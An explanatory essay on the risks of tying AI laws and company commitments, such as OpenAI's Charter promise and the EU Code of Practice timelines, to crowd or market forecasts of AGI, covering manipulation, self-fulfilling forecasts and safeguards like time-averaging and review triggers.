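There is good evidence that AI help improves individuals' forecasts. In an experiment with 991 people, using an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, AI help improved people's forecasts even when researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident.

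The evidence on crowds is much weaker. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would have predicted, but also towards what eventually happened. After he allowed for that, the models had no detectable influence. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as his estimate. It also compared forecasts from just before the release with forecasts from about three months after it, when few people can have been using ChatGPT to forecast, so it is weak evidence about 2026.

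Spiro also found that the crowd and the models already had similar biases before ChatGPT came out. Both overestimated the chances of technology events by about 25 percentage points, perhaps because the models had learned from the same articles that people read. The finding is tentative because it rests on only 16 technology questions. If it holds, people and bots make related errors, and adding bots to a human crowd would help less than the table suggests.

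### Could bots improve neglected questions?

The best argument for admitting bots is that they improve forecasts most on questions few people answer. If only five people from the earlier example forecast a date, the typical error of their average is 5.3 years. Adding two bots reduces it to 4.5 years. Adding the same two bots to a crowd of 100 people reduces the error only from 3.3 years to 3.2.

Bots are also cheap and can keep forecasting after people would lose interest. The makers of the best bots in late 2025 reported spending about $1.40 per question, and hardly any group of people would answer a new question every two hours through the night. The price changes Rasooly and Rozzi made on Manifold lasted longer in markets without recent trading, and a bot that checked a quiet market every day might supply some of the missing attention.

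Some evidence suggests that bots can correct prices. Founders of AI forecasting companies told Astral Codex Ten that they had made large profits on Kalshi and Polymarket, possibly by correcting wrong prices. But founders have reasons to publicise profits and keep quiet about losses, and some trading profits come from speed.

Other results are less encouraging. Douven's models were much less accurate than Manifold's prices, even the prices from when their training data ended, though the models answered from memory without searching for news. On the market questions in ForecastBench, where forecasters see the current price, one analysis found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price and none had demonstrably beaten it. Good Judgment points out that an AI forecast anchored to a market price moves when the market moves. Such a bot adds little to the market it copies. If several bots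 copied a thin market just after someone had pushed its price, they would make the wrong price look like a consensus.

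## What goes wrong when an AI rule or company commitment depends on a crowd forecast?

A misleading forecast quoted by journalists gives readers the wrong impression of AI, but if a law or company commitment depends on it, someone may also act at the wrong time or fail to act when needed. A *trigger* is a stated condition that obliges a government or company to do something once it is met.

The best-known trigger of this kind in AI is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

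OpenAI didn't specify who would judge the odds, or which platform or method to use. In practice, OpenAI itself would decide, even though it is the company that would have to stop competing.

In March 2026, a commentator argued that the condition already held, but the forecasts published at the time gave little support for this claim. The Metaculus date for general AI was in 2033, and even Kokotajlo's median was December 2030. By November, Lifland and colleagues' forecasts came much closer to meeting the condition. Whether it held therefore depended on the month and on which forecast people used, and OpenAI had not committed to using any of them.

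Even a forecast that everyone accepted wouldn't have settled whether the promise applied. Most AGI forecasts count AGI built by any developer, including OpenAI, but the promise concerns a particular rival. Suppose there is a 70% chance of AGI within two years and, if it arrives, a 60% chance that this rival builds it. The rival's chance of success is then 42%, below the threshold. Somebody must also decide whether the rival is "value-aligned", which the Metaculus question doesn't cover.

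### Does the promise still stand?

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published five new principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which doesn't mention the Charter or the promise to help a rival. Altman comes closest when he says he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. He also promises to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change. The blogger caput concluded in *Their principles* that the 2018 promise was gone.

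That goes too far, because OpenAI's website still carried the Charter in August 2026, with the promise unchanged. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed when it restructured, also requires its for-profit company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to pursue its mission. But this is a weaker duty than having to keep the promise, and the agreement doesn't include rewriting the Charter among the changes that require advance notice to the state.

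In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as the guide to its work. The company hasn't withdrawn the promise, but its principles don't include it.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had a different kind of trigger, the arrival of AGI, which would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through OpenAI's announcements. According to a 2024 news report, the two companies had agreed that AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The clause ended on 27 April 2026, when the companies announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress.

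The Microsoft clause depended on whether AGI existed and not on a forecast, except for its profit test, which required somebody to estimate what a system could earn. Because so much money was at stake, the companies kept defining the condition more precisely until they removed it. The condition in the Charter has stayed vague for eight years, perhaps because nobody has had to apply it.

### Forecasts in the EU's rules

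The European Union asks AI companies for forecasts through its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code had 29 signatories by February 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies with the most advanced models define tiers for serious risks, then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

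A company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may consider "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". The experts who led the drafting assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, so a joint forecast would come from a very small crowd, all with an interest in the answer.

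The estimated date does not trigger any safeguard. Companies must state which safeguards they would need once a model *reaches* a tier, and they use measures such as training compute, stage of development or elapsed time to decide when to run extra tests. METR's (2025) sample company framework, based mainly on the Code, takes the same approach and includes a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers.

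More recent commitments don't rest on forecasts either. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability. A voluntary accord between the White House and six AI companies relies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

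No law or company commitment in force seems to use a forecasting platform's aggregate forecast as its trigger. But a legislator could easily write such a law, and Yampolskiy came close to proposing one when he advised the UK Parliament to limit work on superintelligence in light of what prediction markets showed. Most of the problems below would arise only if such a law or commitment were adopted.

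### Triggers that go off by accident

Suppose a law required action once the Community Prediction on a yes-or-no Metaculus question about AGI arriving within two years rose above 50%. The question has 1,900 forecasters, and the Community Prediction is 30%. If 60 newcomers all forecast 60% and none of the earlier forecasters return to the question, the law would require action even though none of the earlier forecasters had changed their minds. Sixty sceptical newcomers could just as easily keep the Community Prediction down when it should rise.

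In April 2022, the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 20 years away to 14 while the number of forecasters grew by a quarter. A law that applied once the forecast fell below 15 years would have taken effect that month, and nobody outside Metaculus could have said whether new evidence or new forecasters had triggered it.

Ordinary noise can also set off a trigger, because a single high reading is enough. Suppose the right forecast is 40%, the threshold is 50%, and the published number varies around the right value with a standard deviation of five points. Each reading then has a 2.3% chance of being above 50%. If officials check every month and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 24%. If they check every week, it is 70%. Real readings resemble the ones just before them, so the true chances would be lower, but they would still grow with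 every check.

Forecasts can also cross a line and come back for good reasons. Take a rule that applies while the Metaculus date is less than seven years away:

| When | Metaculus date | Years away | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 | Yes |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 | No |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 | 3.4 | Yes |

Most of that movement probably came from people changing their minds. Even so, a company would have had to start, stop and restart whatever the rule required within two years. A duty that never lapses would avoid this, but then the most alarming forecast ever published would determine whether the duty applied.

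### Pressure on the number

When a rule or company commitment depends on a forecast, anyone who would gain or lose from it has a reason to try to shift the forecast. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) describes a political party that openly called on its supporters to inflate prices in an election market, presumably to look more popular. A group trying to start or stop a regulation would have more at stake.

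A threshold also makes manipulation cheaper, because the manipulator only has to move the forecast the last few points. With the automated dealer from the earlier example (*b* = $10,000) and a law that applies at 30%, moving the price from 28% to 31% costs about $426. If 28% was right, the manipulator's expected loss is only about $21. Another trader would expect to earn the same $21 by correcting the price, which is little incentive to do it.

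A company that the trigger would bind could also delay publishing an impressive result until the day after an official reading, or keep the result to itself. If the company estimates the odds itself, as the Charter seems to allow, it doesn't need to manipulate a crowd forecast. A company could also give the EU a later date than it really expects, though regulators could check the written assumptions that the Code requires.

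Honest forecasters may also feel pressure to misreport their beliefs. A forecaster might believe the risk is 25%, know that the law applies at 30%, and think that acting too late would be far worse than acting too early. She could enter 35% and tell herself that this is the responsible answer. Her expected Brier score would worsen by the square of the difference between the two probabilities, or 0.01, which is a small penalty for affecting a law. If many people do this independently, there will be no outside campaign to find in the records.

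### Officials who don't trust the number

Suspicion that a forecast has been manipulated can do damage even when it hasn't been. Choo and colleagues tested this at the University of Exeter in 2018 and 2019, in 14 sessions with 12 students each. In each session, eight students traded in a market and four acted as managers, who used the market's prices to choose a policy.

In each round, a computer picked one of three states, X, Y or Z, with equal probability. If the true state was Y, half the traders learned that it wasn't X and the other half learned that it wasn't Z, so together they knew the state. They had two minutes to trade three contracts, one for each state, and only the contract for the true state paid out.

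The managers saw only the price of each trade. Each then voted for a policy suited to X, Y or Z, or for the status quo. A manager earned 400 points for the right policy, lost 400 for a wrong one, and earned 100 for the status quo. A manager who wanted the highest average payoff therefore had to be at least 62.5% sure of a state before voting for its policy.

In some rounds, two of the eight traders were manipulators, who would earn 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half of the sessions, everyone knew whether a round had manipulators. In the other half, the managers and the honest traders knew only that each round had a 50% chance of having them.

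| Round | True state had the highest price | Votes that followed the highest price | Points from trusting the price | Points from the actual votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 93% | 89% | 343 | 312 |
| No manipulators, but people were unsure | 95% | 76% | 374 | 237 |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 59% | 180–230 | under 100 |
| Manipulators, but people were unsure | 68% | 58% | 130–175 | under 100 |

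The second row shows the effect of suspicion alone. The prices were as informative as in the first row, but unsure managers earned 37% less than they would have by trusting the price. Many voted for the status quo, whose share of the votes rose from 2% to 13%.

Manipulators made the market price right less often, but it was still right often enough to be worth following. Many managers voted against it, and as a result the managers did worse than if they had ignored the market and always chosen the status quo. When everyone knew about the manipulators, 30% of votes went to a policy other than the one the price indicated. The managers could have used the size of the price gap as a guide. The highest price pointed to the true state in 25 of the 28 manipulated markets where it was at least four times the next highest.

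The participants were students earning about £21 each in two-minute markets, and real officials have other sources of information. But officials reading an AI forecast have more reason to distrust it than the managers had to distrust their market's price. No group of traders jointly knows when AGI will arrive, and officials can't check the answer after each round, as the managers could, to learn how far to trust the price. Opponents of an expensive rule might not need to move the forecast. They could point to a recent influx of participants, as commenters did in April 2022, and officials might then discount the forecast themselves.

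### When the forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can fail as a trigger even if everyone trusts it and nobody manipulates it, because the action it triggers may change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the risk of a serious AI accident next year is 40% if the government does nothing and 20% if it acts, and the law requires action when the crowd's forecast reaches 30%.

- If forecasters say 40%, the government acts, and the risk drops to 20%.
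- If forecasters say 20%, the government does nothing, and the risk stays at 40%.

Any forecast of 30% or more makes the true risk 20%, and any forecast below 30% makes it 40%. Whatever the crowd publishes will therefore be wrong, even though everyone in it understands the situation perfectly.

No forecast can be self-consistent if the threshold lies between the risk if the government acts (20%) and the risk if it doesn't (40%). With a threshold of 15%, a forecast of 20% would hold because the government would act, and with a threshold of 50%, a forecast of 40% would hold because it wouldn't. But the government would always act under the lower threshold and never under the higher one, so the forecast would affect its decision only at thresholds where the contradiction arises. The contradiction is larger when acting changes the risk more. If acting cut the risk only from 40% to 38%, the forecast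 could never be far wrong.

Forecasters might not be sure that the government would obey its own law. If they thought there was a 50% chance that it would, the risk would be halfway between 20% and 40%, and a forecast of 30% would be right. The forecast could then settle near the threshold, where it would depend more on the wording of the law than on the danger of AI. Honest warnings would also hurt forecasters' scores. Someone whose 40% forecast prompts the government to act has a worse expected Brier score (0.20) than someone who said 20% (0.16).

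Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott studied the same problem in finance in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010). A bank supervisor might watch a bank's share price and step in when the bank seems to be in trouble. If traders expect a rescue, a weak bank's shares hold their value, so they can trade at the same price as those of a sounder bank that the supervisor will leave alone. She then can't tell from the price which bank is weak. They found that market prices and a supervisor's own information complement each other, because she needs her own information to interpret the prices.

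An official looking at AI forecasts would face the same ambiguity. A 20% risk forecast could mean that AI is fairly safe, or that it is dangerous and the crowd expects the government to step in. In the second case, if the official is reassured and does nothing, the risk may turn out to be 40%. The official would need independent evidence about AI, such as test results, to tell the two cases apart, and with good enough evidence would have less need of the forecast.

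The OpenAI Charter has the opposite problem, because helping a rival makes the rival more likely to succeed. Suppose the rival has a 45% chance of building AGI within two years on its own and a 65% chance with OpenAI's help. OpenAI would keep competing if the crowd forecast 45% and would help if it forecast 65%, so either forecast would be correct. The evidence therefore can't determine which one the crowd should publish. A small influx of participants that pushed the number over 50% could decide which one it publishes, and their forecast would then look accurate.

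### Forecasting both options

The usual reply to the circularity problem is to ask forecasters for *conditional forecasts*, which give the risk if the government acts and the risk if it doesn't. In the example these would be 20% and 40%, and both would stay correct whatever the government did. The law could then require action when the risk without action reaches 30%, or when acting would lower the risk by some minimum amount.

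In a market, this takes two sets of contracts. One pays out if there is an accident and the government has acted, and the other if there is an accident and the government hasn't acted. Once the government has decided, the exchange cancels and refunds bets on the other option. In a *decision market*, the government also commits to choosing whichever option has the better price.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026), a research plan for new kinds of market, describes basing real decisions on crowd forecasts as a hard problem. It cites the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who showed that in some decision markets a well-informed trader with no stake in the outcome can profit by causing the worse option to win.

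The refunds make this possible. Suppose there are two contracts on an accident, one that applies if the government acts and one that applies if it doesn't. The first trades at 20 cents, which is correct, and the second at 25 cents, when the true risk is 40%. At these prices, the government will act. A trader who knows the true risks buys the second contract, which raises its price to 40 cents. She can profit only if the government does nothing, because otherwise the exchange will refund these bets. So just before the market closes, she also raises the price of the first contract from 20 to 41 cents. Acting now looks riskier than not acting, so the government does nothing. The exchange refunds her bets on the first contract, so misleading the government costs her nothing. With the automated dealer and *b* = $10,000, she makes about $540 on average from the second contract, and the public faces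 a 40% risk of an accident instead of 20%.

A trader who distorts the price for profit has to trade last, because anyone who saw the wrong price in time could make money by correcting it. Someone who wants to influence the policy rather than make a profit can use the same trick. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could bid up the contract that pays if an accident happens after regulators act. If this persuaded regulators not to act, the contract would be cancelled and the company would get its money back, whereas a manipulator in an ordinary market risks a loss.

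Brown and McCormick point to later work by Yiling Chen and colleagues that requires decision-makers to choose partly at random. If every option has some chance of being chosen, traders can't be sure of a refund, and the market can reward honest forecasts on all the options. For AI policy, this would mean that a government sometimes deliberately acted against the forecasts, which a minister would probably struggle to defend after an accident.

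Conditional forecasts can mislead even when everyone is honest, because governments tend to act when things already look bad. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or fairly safe, and acting always halves the risk:

| | Risk without action | Risk with action | Chance that the government acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| AI is fairly safe | 20% | 10% | 10% |

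Government action halves the risk whether or not AI is dangerous, yet the correct forecast is 28% if the government acts and 24% if it doesn't. The first number is higher only because the government mostly acts when AI is dangerous. Someone who read the two numbers as the effect of the policy would wrongly conclude that acting raises the risk.

Conditional polls avoid the refund problem because nobody stakes money. But they can score only the forecasts for the option the government chose. If it acts, nobody will learn whether 40% was a good estimate of the risk of doing nothing, which is the estimate that justified acting.

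### Why use forecasts at all?

The best reason to use forecast triggers is that they allow people to act before harm occurs. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build and a company starts only when a model reaches the tier that requires it. Unless the company holds the model back, it then has a dangerous model without the safeguard for those 18 months. A forecast trigger could start the work earlier. OpenAI gave a similar reason in its Charter, and the timeline estimates in the EU's Code may be useful for the same purpose.

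False alarms may also be worth tolerating. If missing a real danger would do nine times as much harm as responding to a false one, it makes sense to respond whenever the probability of danger is above 10%. Up to nine in ten alarms at that threshold may then be false, so a false alarm doesn't by itself prove that the trigger is broken.

Companies could rely on the judgement of their boards and safety experts instead of a crowd, but those people can come under pressure too. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review by campaigners, notes that nine of the 11 directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board of the for-profit company it is supposed to control. In OpenAI's favor, its agreement with California keeps the chair of its safety committee off the for-profit board. The agreement also lets the committee stop a release that the company's risk thresholds would allow, which a mechanical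 trigger couldn't do.

Company frameworks can also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which may let a company go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. According to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the EU's AI Office told the Code's signatories in July that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances. A company under commercial pressure may often judge its circumstances exceptional. Privately pressuring 1,900 forecasters would be harder than pressuring a dozen directors, and a public forecast at least leaves a record of when it changed.

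The Exeter experiment also offers some support for automatic triggers. In all four kinds of round, always trusting the price would have earned more than the managers' own votes did, even with manipulators in the market. But the managers' choice of policy had no effect on which state was true, so the experiment did not test circularity. The price was also right at least two-thirds of the time, and there is no comparable evidence of accuracy for AGI forecasts.

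How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on what it triggers. Asking a company to run extra tests or report to a regulator costs little if the forecast was wrong, and affects the forecast outcome less than a drastic response would. The promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing is close to the other extreme, because stopping would be very expensive, hard to undo, and would make the forecast that prompted it more likely to come true.

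## Which safeguards make a forecast-based trigger harder to move?

A law that applied once the Metaculus forecast put general AI less than 15 years away would have taken effect in April 2022, around the time that 70 people joined the question. Most safeguards change the rule for when such a law applies, not the forecast itself. Each has a drawback, usually that the trigger also responds more slowly to real news.

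### Averaging over time

The simplest safeguard is to use the average forecast over the past 90 days instead of the current forecast. If a group pushes a forecast up by 30 points for a week, the 90-day average rises by 30 × 7/90, or about 2.3 points. But if new evidence justifies a lasting 30-point rise, the average takes 45 days to rise by 15 points.

| Averaging period | Effect of a 30-point push held for 7 days | Time for a real change to show by half |
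|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 30 points | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 7 points | 15 days |
| 90 days | 2.3 points | 45 days |
| 180 days | 1.2 points | 90 days |

Averaging also prevents most false alarms from ordinary noise. If the right forecast is 40% and monthly readings vary around it by about five points, a 50% threshold has a 24% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Using the average of the last three readings reduces that chance to at most 0.3%.

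A 90-day median would not change during the week-long push if the forecast was otherwise steady, and it would fully reflect a lasting change after 45 days. If the forecast jumps from 30% to 60% and the threshold is 50%, the median crosses it after 45 days and the 90-day average after 60. If the forecast jumps to 90% instead, the average crosses first, after 30 days.

Averaging a market price over time can make manipulation much more expensive, but only if other traders correct the price. Suppose the automated dealer has *b* = $10,000, a contract is correctly priced at 10%, and a law applies at 20%. A manipulator who pushes the price to 20% once expects to lose about $370. If the law uses a 90-day average and other traders correct the price every day, the manipulator has to push it up again each day and expects to lose about $33,000 in total. If nobody corrects the price, one push is enough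 and the expected loss is about $370.

The same weakness is worse in polls, where newcomers' forecasts can stand for years. The Metaculus date didn't return to its earlier value after April 2022, so a 90-day average would have fallen below 15 years about 75 days later. Averaging protects against a brief spike but only delays the effect of newcomers whose forecasts stay in the aggregate.

Whether the delay is tolerable depends on what the trigger starts. Thompson and Gibbins (2026), in *Managing basis risks effectively*, studied the same trade-off in disaster aid, where agencies release money when the forecast probability of a flood or storm reaches a set level. Waiting makes the forecast more reliable but leaves less time to act. A 45-day delay is a small loss if a safeguard takes 18 months to build, but a long time for a decision about releasing a particular model. Lifland and colleagues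 sharply shortened their forecasts between August and November 2026. If a crowd had made a similar change on 10 November, a 90-day average would have reflected only half of it by Christmas.

### Freezing the crowd

A rule could count only people who had joined the question before the rule was publicly proposed. That would stop a campaign from recruiting new forecasters to set off the trigger. With a later cut-off, a campaign could still recruit people while legislators were debating the proposal.

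Freezing a crowd keeps new people out, but its forecast can still shift when members leave. Suppose half of a frozen crowd of 100 says 20% and the other half says 60%. If 25 of the people who said 20% withdraw, the mean rises from 40% to 47% and the median from 40% to 60%, even though nobody has joined or changed their mind.

A forecasting panel can lose many members even when they are paid. In the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first, and another 4% dropped out before the third (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). If 4% of a frozen crowd of 1,900 left every month, about 710 would remain after two years. Unpaid volunteers might well leave faster.

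Keeping the last forecast of everyone who leaves avoids this problem but makes the aggregate stale. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026. An expert who had given 60% and left the panel before then would still be counted at 60% after the question was answered.

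Freezing the pool of forecasters also works badly with recency weighting, because a small group of members who updated together could still control the forecast. The rule would need to weight everyone equally or require regular updates. A looser version would let newcomers forecast immediately but count their forecasts only after six months. This would give officials warning of a campaign, but better-informed newcomers would have to wait too.

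### Fixed panels

A fixed panel avoids some of these problems because its organisers choose the members and survey them all at the same time. The institute recruited its experts from four groups: computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. It invited highly cited authors, contributors to leading AI models and staff of prominent think tanks, and let them recommend others who met its standards. By late 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey, as had 60 superforecasters recruited through the forecasting company Good Judgment. Most of the superforecasters had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament, and others had qualified through Good Judgment's public site.

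The experts who accept an invitation to forecast can differ as a group from those invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of the invited experts but 28% of participants. Staff of top AI companies made up 18% of the invited experts but 8% of participants. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the results hardly changed.

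The panel would also cost about $740,000 a year in fees at full participation, since experts receive $2,000 a year for completing every survey and superforecasters receive $1,000. A government could afford that, but it would also have to consider the members' interests. Of the 339 experts, 76 work for AI companies. If a trigger would bind their employers and all 76 gave the lowest possible risk estimate, the experts' plain median would fall to about the 36th percentile of the other experts' answers.

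The panel forecasts AGI much later than Metaculus does, though the two define it differently. In the spring 2026 survey, the experts' median was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

Fixed membership keeps newcomers out, but it doesn't remove an error that the members share. One short-term forecast from the same survey already looks too low. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the longest software task, measured by METR in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

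A law would also have to fix the panel's questions and timetable. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for AGI dates in the spring, then asked about catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*), and later about health and wealth (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). Its AGI dates therefore predate the November evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. The law should also specify exactly which figure counts. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a summary of an earlier survey made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI forecasters than the full report did.

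A forecasting panel can also close. RAND selected 50 "Pro Forecasters" from its open forecasting site, and they beat the wider crowd throughout the 2024 season. The programme has since ended, and RAND keeps only an archive of its 3,433 forecasters' work. A law that relied on the panel would need to name a replacement or specify what happens without one.

### Two thresholds instead of one

A rule that applied while the Metaculus date was less than seven years away would have started, stopped and restarted between early 2025 and late 2026. If it had started when the date was less than seven years away and lapsed only when the date was more than nine years away, it would have stayed in force throughout, because the date was never more than about eight years away in the readings listed earlier.

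A gap between the two thresholds also reduces switching caused by noise. Suppose the right forecast is 50% and monthly readings vary around it by about five points. A rule with a single threshold of 50% would start or stop about every second month. A rule that started at 50% and lapsed only below 40% would have about a 24% chance of lapsing in any given year.

The drawback is that mistakes last longer. If the right forecast were 45%, a rule triggered by accident would stay in force for about six months on average. A manipulator would need to succeed only once, so it makes sense to use the 90-day average to decide when the rule starts, and to have it expire after a year unless the forecast is still above the threshold.

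### Requiring several forecasts to agree

A campaign that can move a poll may not be able to move a market and a panel as well. Suppose a poll, a market and a panel each have a 10% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real danger, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One forecast is enough | 10% if it is the only one used | 80% if it is the only one used |
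| Any two of the three must agree | 2.8% | 90% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 51% |

Requiring any two of the three platforms' forecasts to agree reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but misses almost half of the real dangers. The true gains would be smaller, because people on each platform read the others' forecasts, and a manipulator who moved one forecast might move the others too.

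The three forecasts must also concern the same event. If a law required agreement that general AI was less than 15 years away, the expert panel's median of 2050 could block the trigger under the all-three rule. Under the two-of-three rule, the deciding forecast would be from Manifold's play-money market, which is easy to move.

### Minimum crowds and minimum money

A law could ignore a forecast that came from too few people or too little money. For a poll with Metaculus's recency weights, a minimum number of forecasters helps only a little. If no regulars return, about 43 newcomers who agree with each other can take over a yes-or-no question with 1,000 forecasters, and about 138 can take over one with 10,000. The newcomers would also count toward the minimum. A better rule would require a minimum number of established forecasters who had updated in the past month.

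The law could require that moving a market's price from 50% to 55% cost at least $100,000. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI would fail this test. A government could meet the requirement by paying for an automated dealer with *b* of about $950,000. If the dealer started at 50%, it could lose at most *b* ln 2, or about $660,000.

That gives less protection than it seems to. The manipulator has to put up $100,000, but if 50% is the right probability, they get most of it back on average and expect to lose only about $4,800. The requirement keeps out people without much money, but a large company could easily afford to move the price. The larger dealer also gives informed traders more to gain from correcting the price, which may be the main benefit on a contract that settles in a few months.

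### Publishing who is behind the forecast

The number of newcomers can understate their influence on a forecast, because a few of them can hold much of the weight. Without naming anyone, a platform supplying an official forecast could publish the newcomers' share of the weight, and the aggregate with and without everyone who joined in the past 90 days.

Publishing the newcomers' share is probably the easiest safeguard to adopt, and it would have answered much of what commenters were asking in April 2022. But officials who saw a large share might dismiss a forecast that was right, as suspicious managers dismissed sound prices in the Exeter experiment. Publishing the aggregate both with and without newcomers reduces that risk, because officials could see whether the newcomers had made any difference.

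### A review instead of an automatic measure

Crossing the threshold could require a government to start a review, with a deadline and a published decision, instead of imposing a measure. Suppose five of every ten alarms are false. An automatic rule would impose five unnecessary measures. Reviewers who judged correctly four times out of five would impose only one unnecessary measure, but they would also reject one of the five needed ones.

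Thompson and Gibbins recommend matching the action to the confidence of the forecast. If an aid agency acts whenever a reliable forecast reaches 75%, one in four of those alarms will be false, even when the system works well. They suggest using less certain forecasts for low-cost measures that nobody will regret, such as teaching people about a risk. A review of AI safeguards is a similar measure.

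Experimental evidence on whether people do better than an automatic rule comes from banking. *Contingent convertible bonds* are loans to a bank that turn into shares, or lose their value, when the bank gets into trouble. They are meant to strengthen a failing bank without taxpayers' money. Some economists want the bank's share price to be the trigger, because prices reflect what traders expect.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018) describes two experiments with 658 student volunteers. In each session, ten traders bought and sold an asset worth between $2 and $8. In some sessions, conversion happened automatically if the median price fell below $5. In others, three students acting as regulators saw the price and decided whether to convert. They earned money for converting only when the asset's original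 value was below the trigger level. Conversion raised the asset's value by $2 in some sessions and lowered it by $2 in others.

Both methods worked well when the asset's value was far from $5 but often made mistakes when it was close. The automatic trigger made fewer mistakes when conversion raised the value, and the regulators usually made fewer when conversion lowered it.

A law that requires action when the accident risk is high resembles the case where conversion raises the value, because the action removes the danger that triggered it. OpenAI's promise to help a leading rival resembles the other case, because helping makes the rival's success more likely. The experiments therefore suggest an automatic trigger for the law and human judgement for the promise.

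That is weaker support for automatic laws than it sounds, because the student regulators had little information. Davis and Prescott (2017) found that the automatic trigger still did better in the value-raising case when regulators sometimes learned the asset's true value. Traders tended to assume that regulators always knew it, so prices were misleading when they didn't. Real reviewers would have test results and could question the company, though the company could also lobby them. Regulators who could pay to wait for better information did so too often, which is a good reason to give a review a deadline.

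Adding another market doesn't solve the problem either. Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013), in *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*, let traders bet on whether the regulators would convert, which in theory should have made the asset's price easier to interpret. The added market narrowed the range of values at which mistakes happened but did little to reduce their number.

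Since mistakes cluster near the threshold, a rule could combine review with an automatic trigger. With a threshold of 50%, for example, a forecast between 40% and 60% would start a review, and one that stayed above 60% for 90 days would start the measure automatically.

### Triggers based on measured capabilities

A rule that takes effect when a model passes a test, like those in many company frameworks, avoids the composition effect entirely, because new forecasters can't change a test score. But test results can come too late.

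Banks have had this problem with their bonds. Every convertible bond issued by 2018 used an accounting trigger, usually the bank's own capital as a share of its risk-adjusted assets. Wang's *Are CoCo bonds better than common equity as capital for financial stability* estimates that this ratio was 13.5% at Bear Stearns in the month before its rescue and reports 10.1% at Lehman Brothers in the month before its bankruptcy. Silicon Valley Bank had 15.4% right before regulators closed it. These ratios made the banks look healthy, and Wang adds that managers can manipulate such ratios.

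*CoCos in Europe*, by Martino, Nigro and Vos, found that in their first decade in Europe, contingent convertible bonds never absorbed losses while a bank was still operating normally. When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, Swiss regulators wiped out about 16 billion francs of these bonds as part of its rescue by UBS, although the bank's capital was still above the preset trigger (ETF Stream, *Credit Suisse AT1 bond wipe out risks contagion in European bank financing*). The automatic trigger did not activate in time, and officials used their own judgement instead. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Limits of Contingent Convertible Bonds* (2025) found that banks with more of these bonds did no better in that month's panic, and that their shares did worse.

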